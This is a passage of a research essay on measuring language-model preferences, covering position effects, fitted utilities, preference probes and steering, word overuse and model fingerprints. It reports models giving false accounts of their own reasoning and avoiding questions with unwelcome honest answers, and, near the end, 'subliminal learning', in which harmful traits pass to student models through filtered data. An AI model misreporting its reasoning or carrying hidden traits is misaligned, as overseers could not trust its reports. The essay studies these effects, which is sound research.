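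The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment with a more compact layout that gave the same figures, the small Llama model's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015. Suppose a safe portfolio has a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and a risky one has 12 and 40. Their values under the formula are 3.9 and −3.9 with the original layout, and 5.0 and 11.7 with the compact one, so the model should switch from the safe portfolio to the risky one.

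That reversal is smaller when expressed as probabilities. This model's κ is so small that its predicted probability of choosing the safe portfolio is 57% with the original layout and 47% with the compact one. The larger Llama model responds more strongly to content, and its β barely changed between the two layouts, from 0.0048 to 0.0050. Ministral had looked the most risk-averse of the twelve models, but its β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with the compact layout, below those of Gemma 2 and the larger Llama model. A ranking of models by risk aversion therefore applies only to the prompt format used to produce it.

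### What this means for paraphrases

Features unrelated to value had the most influence when options were nearly tied, as near-equivalent paraphrases are. In the portfolio experiments, the average size of the position effect ranged from 0.17 to 1.38 across the open-weight models. In four of the seven, it was larger than 0.405, the log-odds gap that corresponds to a 60–40 lean towards "sofa". The effect might be different for captions, but anyone who shows a model two captions in only one order could easily mistake a position effect for a preference in wording.

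Even when a model writes freely, without options labelled A and B, its context contains features unrelated to which word is better. In Lovering and colleagues' prompts, mentioning one colour before the other changed the odds. A user who writes "couch or sofa" in a request might similarly affect which word the model uses, though none of these experiments tested that.

A fairer test of the lean towards "sofa" would use both orders, several wordings of the request and, in some trials, a third caption that is plainly worse because it puts the cat on the floor. If the content effect stayed near 0.405 throughout, the model would have a stable lean towards the word, though this could still be a habit rather than a preference. If the effect were 0.4 with one wording and −0.3 with another, the model would have no consistent lean.

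## Choices between unequal tasks, and what happens inside the model

A steady 60–40 lean towards "sofa" could be a habit or a slight preference, and we can't tell which from the odds. Choices between plainly different tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, provide better evidence. Researchers can check whether thousands of these choices fit a single ranking, and look inside the network for a state that causes them.

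### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers to get the percentage favoring each outcome.

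They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the random utility model that Buchanan and Foster used for investments. Each outcome *x* has a utility that varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$, and the outcome with the higher utility on the day wins:

$$\text{chance that } x \text{ beats } y = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = v_x + v_y$$

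Here *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed percentages.

Suppose a model picks a parrot over a kayak 76 per cent of the time and a kayak over a mug 76 per cent of the time, and the variances of any two options' utilities add up to 1. Each gap in utility is then about 0.71, so the gap between the parrot and the mug is about 1.41, and the model should pick the parrot over the mug 92 per cent of the time. If it picked the parrot only half the time, no set of utilities would fit all three results.

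A good fit is informative because each pair is a separate prompt. Random answers would produce a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

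Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". The models' choices are consistent, but that requires only that a model place all the outcomes on one scale. A system that always picked the outcome it predicted most newspaper readers would pick could be just as consistent.

Their most disputed result compares the value of human lives in different countries. For each country *X*, they fitted a curve, $U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$, to the utility of saving *N* lives there, then used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life.

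### When "no preference" is an allowed answer

According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), these utilities stayed coherent when the questions were translated into seven languages, rephrased, given new option labels or preceded by unrelated text. But none of these changes allowed the model to decline to choose.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale had five points, with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle for every pair.

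This is strong evidence that a forced choice can create a ranking that the model won't otherwise endorse. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o values the lives equally, because post-training may have taught it that "no preference" is the proper answer. A model that picks the neutral option may be indifferent or just unwilling to state a preference, and forcing it to choose wouldn't distinguish indifference from a slight preference. The small-improvement test would help, for example by offering 11 lives in one country against 10 in another with the neutral option still available. A model that valued the lives equally would always take the 11, while one with an exchange rate of ten to one would sometimes take the 10.

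Khan and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a choice of wording. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, while keeping the content and length the same. Five models then judged 600 pairs of letters. Three changes to the procedure each shifted the ratings significantly on three of the six contrasts, though not always the same three:

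- rating each letter separately instead of comparing the two
- giving a reason before the rating
- judging as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach

A change of tone is larger than a change from "sofa" to "couch", and a recruiter could have good reasons to care about it. If even these judgements depend on the procedure, a small tendency to choose one synonym over another should probably be tested with several procedures before anyone calls it stable.

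### Stated values and choices in context

A stated preference is one a model gives when asked, and a revealed preference is one inferred from its choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how far the two agree in 24 models, and how that agreement depends on the answers allowed. For stated preferences, they asked each model to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in pairs. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which each course of action served different values. In some versions the model had to pick a side, while in others it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

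When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers for stated preferences, models gave them in 48.2 to 100 per cent of comparisons. The researchers excluded these answers, ranked the 16 values from the rest, and computed the rank correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 means the lists have the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| Comparing values | Choosing in dilemmas | Rank correlation |
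|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The improvement in the second row makes sense if many forced answers are close to random. Removing them leaves the comparisons in which the model leans clearly one way, and those predict its behaviour better. The third row collapses because so many answers were neutral that few decisive choices remained to build a ranking from, so it doesn't show that models act against their stated values.

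Ordinary writing always forces a choice. A model finishing a caption has to write "sofa", "couch" or some other word, and can't write "either". Its tendency to favor one word in captions is therefore the kind of result that tends to vanish when a neutral answer is available.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

The dilemmas in *Mind the Gap* are hypothetical, so the model's choice has no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could choose a shorter or longer version of the same job, such as alphabetizing 10 words or 20. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when both jobs needed the same amount of text. The difference grew with the models' general ability.

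In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues corrected for position and expressed the results as Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question was typically over 600 points, which means it would choose the favourite 97 per cent of the time. A 60–40 lean towards "sofa" equals about 70 points on this scale. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome (−310 points) and obscene questions (−463), and they favoured well-written questions over badly written ones.

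Nearly every model chose synthetic questions over every category of real ones. Wang and colleagues made the synthetic questions by letting models write freely, then composing questions that would draw out similar text. They call the models' choices "leisure" seeking, but a plainer description is that models choose tasks whose answers they were already likely to write. Described that way, the finding resembles the lean towards "sofa" on a larger scale, and it could also come from habit.

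The experiment makes the model do the task it chooses. This is a standard way to get honest answers from people, because someone who dislikes sorting words may have to sort them if they choose carelessly. It works for a model only if doing the task matters to the model, which is part of what the experiment is meant to find out. The design does rule out the possibility that models say they like a task and then do something else.

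A person who wants an outcome will usually work harder for it. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* proposed testing models in this way, and Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran such a test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven models over outcomes such as saving lives in particular countries or enacting particular policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's ranking. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

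| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A high-utility outcome against a low-utility one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2 per cent is no different from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. The appeal to do well helped in 25 of the 28, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect the improvement.

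Defenders of the utilities could reply that the contrast may have been too mild, since a low-ranked outcome was often still a good one, such as saving lives in another country. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fiction, although harmful outcomes from the same sort of sponsor did lower the quality of the writing. And a preference could guide choices without raising effort, as when a conscientious translator prefers some clients but works equally hard for all of them. Even so, on a dispositional account, someone with a preference tends to pursue the same end in several ways, so the result counts against treating a fitted utility as a desire. If a strong and consistent ranking of human lives doesn't lead a model to write a better essay, a lean of 70 Elo points towards a synonym is unlikely to affect anything else it does.

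### A preference vector inside the network

All of these studies infer a preference from behaviour. Gilg and colleagues looked for an internal state that meets their three conditions for an evaluative representation: it predicts the model's preferences, changes with them, and controls the model's choices.

They collected 6,000 tasks from five public sources, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and let each model choose one to complete. From each model's choices, they fitted a utility to each task. Next they gave the model each task on its own and recorded its activations, the list of numbers that the network holds for each token and updates from layer to layer. For Gemma, they used the list of 5,376 numbers at the marker that closes the user's turn.

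A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat\mu = w \cdot x + b$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, $\hat\mu$ is the predicted utility, and training on 4,000 tasks sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Gilg and colleagues call *w* the preference vector. They tuned the method on 1,000 more tasks and tested it on the last 1,000.

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
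|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| The same, for a topic left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Task matching an added interest ranks first of 50 | 36 of 40 trials | 26 of 28 trials |
| Relative score of harmful and harmless tasks reverses for an evil character | Yes | No, the gap only shrinks |
| Change in choice from steering | 94 points | 6 points (up to 17 at greater strengths) |

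High correlations alone don't satisfy even the first condition. If a model likes mathematics, a probe could score well by detecting equations, which would only show that it can identify the type of task. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a text into numbers representing its content. The probes on the models' own activations predicted utilities better, especially on topics left out of training. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, used a simpler encoder and found a correlation of 0.35 on left-out topics, compared with 0.82 for the probe on Gemma's activations. But a probe on Gemma's base model reached 0.63, so much of the information that predicts the assistant's choices was present before post-training.

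The second condition requires the evaluation to change while the task stays the same. Gilg and colleagues told the model that it adored or hated cheese. The resulting changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. They also wrote ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, which gave the character either a passion or a distaste for a subject. The difference in the probe's scores was usually largest for the task on that subject, as the table shows.

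In a more demanding test with an evil character, the researchers presented finished answers to harmful and harmless requests as the model's own, then recorded the probe's scores. Harmful answers scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones under Gemma's default persona, but 1.15 higher under the evil character. When the text encoder was given the same conversations, including the instructions, it scored harmful answers lower in both cases (by 3.23 and 1.01). The encoder's scores did reverse in a similar test where the instructions told the model to lie, so some of these shifts can be predicted from the text alone.

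### Steering the choice

To test the third condition, Gilg and colleagues altered the activations while Gemma was reading a pair of tasks. At every token of one task they added a multiple of the preference vector, and at every token of the other they subtracted it:

$$x' = x \pm c\,\bar{n}\,\hat{w}$$

Here $\hat w$ is the preference vector scaled to length 1, $\bar n$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, and *c* is the strength. As *c* increased from −0.06 to +0.06, the chance that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 per cent, on pairs of tasks where the model had no clear preference to begin with. Gilg and colleagues picked the final range of strengths after seeing the results, so the evidence for a large effect is stronger than the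 evidence for the exact endpoints.

The model also seems to evaluate the tasks before it chooses between them, and to do both before it computes any logits. Steering worked when applied to the task tokens in layers 17 to 26. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end-of-turn marker from one run to the other. Copying them at a single layer often reversed the choice if the layer was between 28 and 34, but almost never if it was later. Because the evaluation seems to come before the logits, a "preference" read from the network appears to be more than the probability of its next token.

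In a small trial on Qwen, with ten pairs of tasks, steering moved choices by at most 6 points at a strength of 0.05 and at most 17 points at strengths up to 2, although the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. Qwen therefore meets the first condition and much of the second, but not yet the third. When the researchers deleted the preference vector from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99 per cent of its choices stayed the same, and deleting random directions changed more choices. Adding the vector is enough to control a choice, but the network evidently doesn't need it, presumably because other directions carry the same information. Steering a model towards "sofa" therefore wouldn't show that the model normally arrives at the word this way.

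The vector's score also separated true statements from false ones in Gemma, by 1.9 standard deviations. The vector may therefore encode something broader than a preference for a task, such as whether a piece of text is good or acceptable in general. That would be useful for a study of wording, since captions also vary in quality.

### Preference or compliance?

The vector might track how well a task fits the persona the model has been told to play. An evil character is supposed to choose harmful tasks, so a vector that tracked whether a task follows the instructions would reverse in the same way as one that tracked whether the task is good.

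Gilg and colleagues offer several replies to the idea that the vector stands for compliance. They could steer the evil character into choosing harmless tasks, against its instructions. If the vector stood for compliance, a positive push should have favoured the harmful task wherever they applied it. Steering also worked when the character's description appeared in an earlier turn of the conversation. Some instructions conflicted, such as loving maths and hating cheese when the task was a maths problem about cheese, and the probe then followed the model's own way of resolving the conflict. Finally, the researchers had trained the probe without persona instructions.

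The steering result is the most persuasive of these, but it rules out only a simple version of the objection. A vector that made one task stand out as "the one to do" would produce the same result, even if the model didn't evaluate the task as good. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on following instructions or on how salient a task is.

The same probe works to some extent for other characters. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the default assistant's, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should do no better than that. The probe's predictions reached +0.243, which is weak but positive. Steering with the assistant's vector moved six other characters' choices from about 5 to about 95 per cent on average. The transfer almost disappeared in a version of Qwen that the researchers had retrained,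 rather than instructed, to be sadistic (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05 in the two directions). The conference abstract by Gilg and colleagues describes the representation as "largely shared across personas". The full paper claims only that some information transfers, which fits these results better.

### Words planned in advance and words disowned

Two 2025 studies from the AI company Anthropic concern single words rather than whole tasks. They address the slightly different question of whether a model can be said to intend a word before it appears.

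*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

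This is good evidence of something like an intention, because the model planned a word and chose the earlier words in order to reach it. It is much weaker evidence of a preference. Both candidates were active, and the model may have used "rabbit" because it is common in text about carrots. Likewise, a plan to end a caption with "sofa" would show that the word did not come only from the last random draw, but the plan itself could have come from habit.

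*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests whether a model treats a word as its own. The experimenter wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude models tended to answer that it was an accident. In other trials, the experimenter also inserted the model's internal pattern for "bread" at earlier positions, as if the model had already been thinking of bread. The models then accepted the word as intended more often.

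The visible text was the same in both kinds of trial, so the models' answers must have depended partly on the earlier internal state. But the test works only with a word that clearly doesn't belong. "Couch" suits a caption about a cat nearly as well as "sofa" does, and the model gives it a probability of 40 per cent. If someone swapped one for the other, the model would probably accept either, so we would learn nothing about which it favoured.

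The same experiment also gives reason to doubt models' explanations of their wording. After accepting a planted word, a model could then give a reason for choosing it, even though the experimenter had inserted it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found a similar mismatch in arithmetic. When asked how it had added two numbers, the model described carrying the one, but the researchers had traced a different calculation inside it.

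Asking for the explanation first doesn't solve the problem. Doing so shifted the ratings of cover letters in Khan and colleagues' experiment and strengthened the effect of position in some of Buchanan and Foster's models, so a reason given in advance helps produce the choice it is meant to explain. A better approach is to treat an explanation as a prediction and test it. If a model's explanation for writing "sofa" is that the user is British, the odds of "sofa" should fall when the user is American and the prompt is otherwise unchanged.

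### How to test a choice between paraphrases

Gilg and colleagues tested choices between tasks. Their method could be adapted to test whether a choice between near-equivalent paraphrases draws on the same kind of state.

The experiment would start with about a thousand pairs of captions that blind readers judge to be equally good, "sofa" and "couch" among them. For each pair, the researchers would ask the model to choose a caption, put the options in both orders and remove the effect of position. They would also show the model each caption on its own and read the preference vector. A base model would supply the odds of the two wordings in ordinary text. The analysis would then fit

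$$\ell_i = a + b f_i + c v_i$$

where, for pair *i*, ℓ is the log-odds of the model's choice, *f* is the log-odds in ordinary text and *v* is the difference between the two captions' scores on the preference vector. If leans in wording are only habits learned from usage, *b* should be positive and *c* close to zero. If *c* is clearly positive, some of the lean goes with an internal evaluation that usage doesn't explain.

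A value of *c* near zero would mean little if the probe couldn't detect differences as small as these. The researchers would therefore need to find the smallest improvement it can detect, using pairs in which one caption is slightly better, such as "on the blue couch" for a photograph of a blue couch. They could also tell the model that it dislikes the word "couch" and check that the score of the "couch" caption falls. A neutral sentence that mentions the word would serve as a control, because repeating a word can change its odds without changing any preference for it.

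Finally, the researchers would steer the model by adding the preference vector to the tokens of the "couch" caption. They would check whether the model then chose that caption and whether it also used "couch" when writing freely about other rooms. Because steering can create a new preference, success would be evidence about the original lean only if *c* had already been positive before steering.

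## What one output shows and what thousands show

That experiment requires access to a model's internal activations, but most users see only its text. What they can infer from the text depends on how many outputs they have and the settings that produced them.

### What one draw is worth

Suppose one person thinks a model gives "sofa" a probability of 60 per cent and "couch" 40, and another thinks it's the other way round. The model writes "sofa". By Bayes' rule, that output multiplies the odds in favour of the first view by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Someone who had thought both views equally likely should now give the first a 60 per cent chance. A second "sofa", from a fresh conversation, would raise that to 69 per cent, while a "couch" would bring it back to 50.

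It is harder to tell a 60–40 lean from an even split, because the two possibilities are closer together and each "sofa" multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Researchers often plan such a test to have a 5 per cent chance of reporting a lean when there is none and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of draws they need is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

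where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to those two percentages. The gap between the hypotheses is squared, so small leans are expensive to detect. A 51–49 lean would take about 19,600 draws.

The draws also have to be independent. A model that has written "couch" once tends to repeat it, so several mentions in one story are closer to a single draw. Suppose someone collects 100 stories that each mention the furniture five times, and the correlation between mentions in the same story is 0.8. The 500 mentions then carry about as much information as 500/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or 119, independent draws, which is too few for the test above.

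### When the settings hide the odds

Counting word choices across fresh conversations estimates the odds at the temperature the operator chose. If "sofa" appears in 69 per cent of replies at temperature 0.5, the split at temperature 1 is 60–40, because raising the observed odds to the power of the temperature reverses the effect of the lower setting. This correction becomes unreliable at low temperatures. At 0.1, a 60–40 split produces "sofa" 98 per cent of the time, and there is a 42 per cent chance that 50 replies will contain no "couch" at all. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so a thousand replies reveal no more about the size of the split than one does.

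Discarding unlikely tokens can mislead in a similar way. Top-p sampling at 90 per cent keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities total at least that much and drops the rest. Suppose a model gives "sofa" 0.92, "couch" 0.06 and other words 0.02. "Sofa" alone passes the threshold, so "couch" never appears. With nothing discarded, about 12 of 200 replies would use "couch", and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 240,000. A reader who doesn't know the settings could easily conclude the model never uses the word.

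Identical settings don't guarantee identical text, because rounding errors vary with the load on the server. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The replies matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The full replies included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. When the engineers changed the software so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 replies were the same.

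Queens is part of New York City, so the two phrases are nearly paraphrases. The model's own odds were probably close to even despite the split of 992 to 8, because rounding errors can presumably reverse the order of two tokens only if their scores are nearly equal. The 992 reflects how often the server's load tipped the calculation towards "Queens". At temperature 1, the same model might well have produced "New York City" much more often.

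### How one token can redirect an answer

Most of the 80 Feynman texts must have separated at later tokens, since the first split produced only two versions. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, this divergence is a particular problem for models that reason at length. Small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and affect how many answers are right.

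Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for individual tokens at which the likely final answer changes. They gave GPT-3.5 about 30 questions from each of seven tasks and recorded one answer per question. At each token in an answer, they tried every alternative that the model had given a probability of at least 5 per cent, up to ten, and generated 30 continuations from each. This showed how the spread of final answers changed as the text grew.

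In one case, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most common result until the 34th token, where the model began to write "Mia Sara", the name of an actress born in a different year. From then on, the model was nearly certain to give the wrong answer. That token stated a false fact, so its influence is easy to understand. The result was stranger for a school mathematics problem, where the leading answer switched between \$3,528 and \$504 depending on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by", another likely token, at one point in its working. Both were wrong, although the correct answer, 21, had been the most probable at the start.

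A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63 per cent of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43 per cent of answers to general knowledge questions and 7 per cent of short stories that had to finish with one of two given endings. It found none in answers to a simple puzzle about coins. These figures may be too high because Bigelow and colleagues weighted each continuation by its probability, even though likelier continuations already appear more often in a sample. One short, predictable continuation could therefore dominate a batch of 30 and make the spread of answers change abruptly.

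Bigelow and colleagues compare this with human speech. Someone who means to say that Billy woke up in a "hotel" but says "hole" is unlikely to change the story to fit, but a language model might. Their suggestion that models decide what to say as they go is too strong as a general claim, since Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. Still, an early accident can shape much of what follows. If a model happens to draw "couch", its story may later include a joke about couch potatoes. A reader might take the joke as a sign of the model's sense of humour, but it depended on the model drawing "couch", and six draws in ten would have produced "sofa" instead.

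### Words that models overuse

With enough text, chance variation averages out and small tendencies become visible. The best-known case is the word "delve". Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many.

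In all, 379 style words appeared much more often than expected, and two-thirds of them were verbs. During the COVID pandemic, almost all the words that suddenly became more common were about subject matter, such as "remdesivir". Kobak and colleagues concluded that authors had used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts.

If models caused the whole increase, 27 out of every 28 abstracts with "delves" would not have contained the word without them. One rare word can therefore be good evidence that a model helped produce a text, though it doesn't show why the model used the word. Common words are much weaker evidence because people use them anyway.

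Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, give the example of "these". It appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33 per cent. The gap of 17 points understates the use of models, because some of the abstracts that went through a model would have contained "these" anyway. If *q* is the observed share, *p* the expected share and *b* the share of texts that went through a model, then

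$$b \ge \frac{q-p}{1-p} = \frac{0.50-0.33}{1-0.33} \approx 0.25$$

The bound equals the true share only if every text that goes through a model contains the word. A large set of marker words comes closer to meeting this condition, because nearly every such text will contain at least one of them. Holzwarth and colleagues applied sets of this kind to full papers and estimated that 89 per cent of those published in December 2025 showed signs of a model's help, which may have been no more than light editing. For 2024 abstracts, they estimated 31 per cent, more than twice the earlier minimum, although they used a different collection of papers.

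Predictions of what people would have written without models get less certain each year. Some authors may have picked up the models' style, while others now avoid the best-known marker words. Holzwarth and colleagues expect these effects to be smaller than that of direct editing. Published text is also only an indirect measure of a model's own word probabilities, because authors can delete whatever sounds wrong to them before publishing.

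Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two small versions of Llama 3.2, a base model and one that had been through post-training. They gave both models the first half of each of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The post-trained model used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base model. For "nuanced" the figures were 51 and 0.6, though the 0.6 represents only about one occurrence in the base model's whole output. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of these were also more frequent in its output than in the real second halves.

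That points to post-training but doesn't show which part of it was responsible. Juzek and Ward suspected human feedback, so they tested whether raters like these words. They had the post-trained model write many versions of the same abstracts, then picked 30 pairs in which the two versions were similar in length but one had many of the overused words and the other had few. Their raters came from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire people for this work. The raters chose the version with more of the words in 52.4 per cent of 4,039 ratings.

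Detecting a lean this small takes about 3,400 independent ratings by the sample-size formula above. The study had that many ratings, but they were not independent, because each person judged up to 20 pairs and all the ratings came from the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also ran an analysis that allows for this, but they report significance for a comparison with zero instead of with an even split of 50 per cent. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52.4 per cent is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that raters favour these words, but less than Juzek and Ward suggest.

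The experiment left out every version containing "delve" or another of the most notorious words, so it didn't test those directly. The use of "nuanced" had increased more than that of any other word between the base model and the post-trained one. But when the version with more of the overused words included "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent for the other pairs. They may have begun to notice the word and dislike it.

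If the 52.4 per cent is real, it could cause large changes. In the Bradley–Terry model it corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. Training to the optimum with a penalty weight of 0.1 would then multiply the odds of the favoured version by 2.6, and a weight of 0.02 would multiply them by about 120. Typicality bias is an unlikely cause, because it favours familiar wording and the base model hardly used these words. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may take impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality. Whatever the raters' reason, the model's frequent use of "underscore" would come from a reward for pleasing them, though they may barely have noticed the word.

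Models overuse sentence patterns as well as words. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the pattern "not X, but Y" and argues that human feedback is probably the main cause. It acknowledges that this is an inference, because its measurements compare post-trained models with people and include no base models.

### Distinct styles and similar answers

Small tendencies in wording can also identify which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It correctly identified the source of 97.1 per cent of new texts, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

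This is possible even if each choice of words reveals very little, because one text contains many such choices. Suppose two models have opposite 60–40 leans on a large number of synonym pairs. Each choice multiplies the odds in favour of one model by 1.5, though sometimes it favours the wrong one. On average, about 37 independent choices are enough to reach odds of 20 to 1, and a page of text could easily contain that many. A single output can therefore be strong evidence of which model wrote it, even though it is almost no evidence of any particular lean.

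Sun and colleagues traced the differences mainly to how often each model uses particular words. But the classifier still worked after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the texts, so some of the differences must be in the texts' content. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), which reviews this research, describes the patterns as fingerprints that persist across model families and types of prompt.

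On the revealed-preference view, such stable tendencies might count as preferences. The other accounts require more than a pattern reliable enough to identify the model. Handwriting can also identify a person, but we don't infer from slanted letters that the writer wants them to slant.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Its main example is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", and it reports that the answers fall into two clusters.

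Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example and found that the answers don't form two clusters. They checked this in several ways, including by labelling what each answer compared time to. They also object to the baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe, even if people wrote them all. Schaeffer and colleagues still found some similarity when they used a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether models are as uniform as the original paper claims.

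*Artificial Hivemind* also concluded that developers would have to fix the problem in training, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. This fits the earlier finding that asking for several responses at once brings out alternatives that don't appear after a plain request. If a model always offers the same metaphor, the way people ask for it may be part of the reason.

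Two models can give similar answers in distinct styles. Both might compare time to a river in 80 per cent of their answers, with one usually writing "Time is a river" and the other "Time flows like a river". A classifier could tell them apart by the verb, even though the metaphor is the same. That metaphor would probably come from something the models share, such as similar training text, so it would be poor evidence of a preference specific to either model.

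### Traits hidden in unrelated text

A model's outputs can also carry traces of a trait that has nothing to do with their subject. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the design in four steps:

1. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
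2. The teacher produces text on something unrelated, such as continuing lists of numbers.
3. Researchers fine-tune another model, the student, on that text, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student questions about the trait, such as what its favourite animal is.

Between the second and third steps, the researchers remove any output that refers to the trait. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured owls still named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Students also picked up harmful behaviour from numbers generated by teachers that other training had made broadly harmful, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations.

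The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student start from the same model. One explanation is that tokens are entangled. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this idea to Zur and colleagues. A network can't adjust every token's score independently, so raising the score of "owl" may also slightly raise that of "087". A student that learns to produce "087" a little more often may then also raise "owl". Tokens would be entangled differently in a student with different weights, so learning the same numbers wouldn't raise "owl".

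Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait depends on the few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would likely produce different tokens. Hiding these positions from the student during training removed most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Blank and colleagues described the same process in terms of activations. An instruction to love owls acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning.

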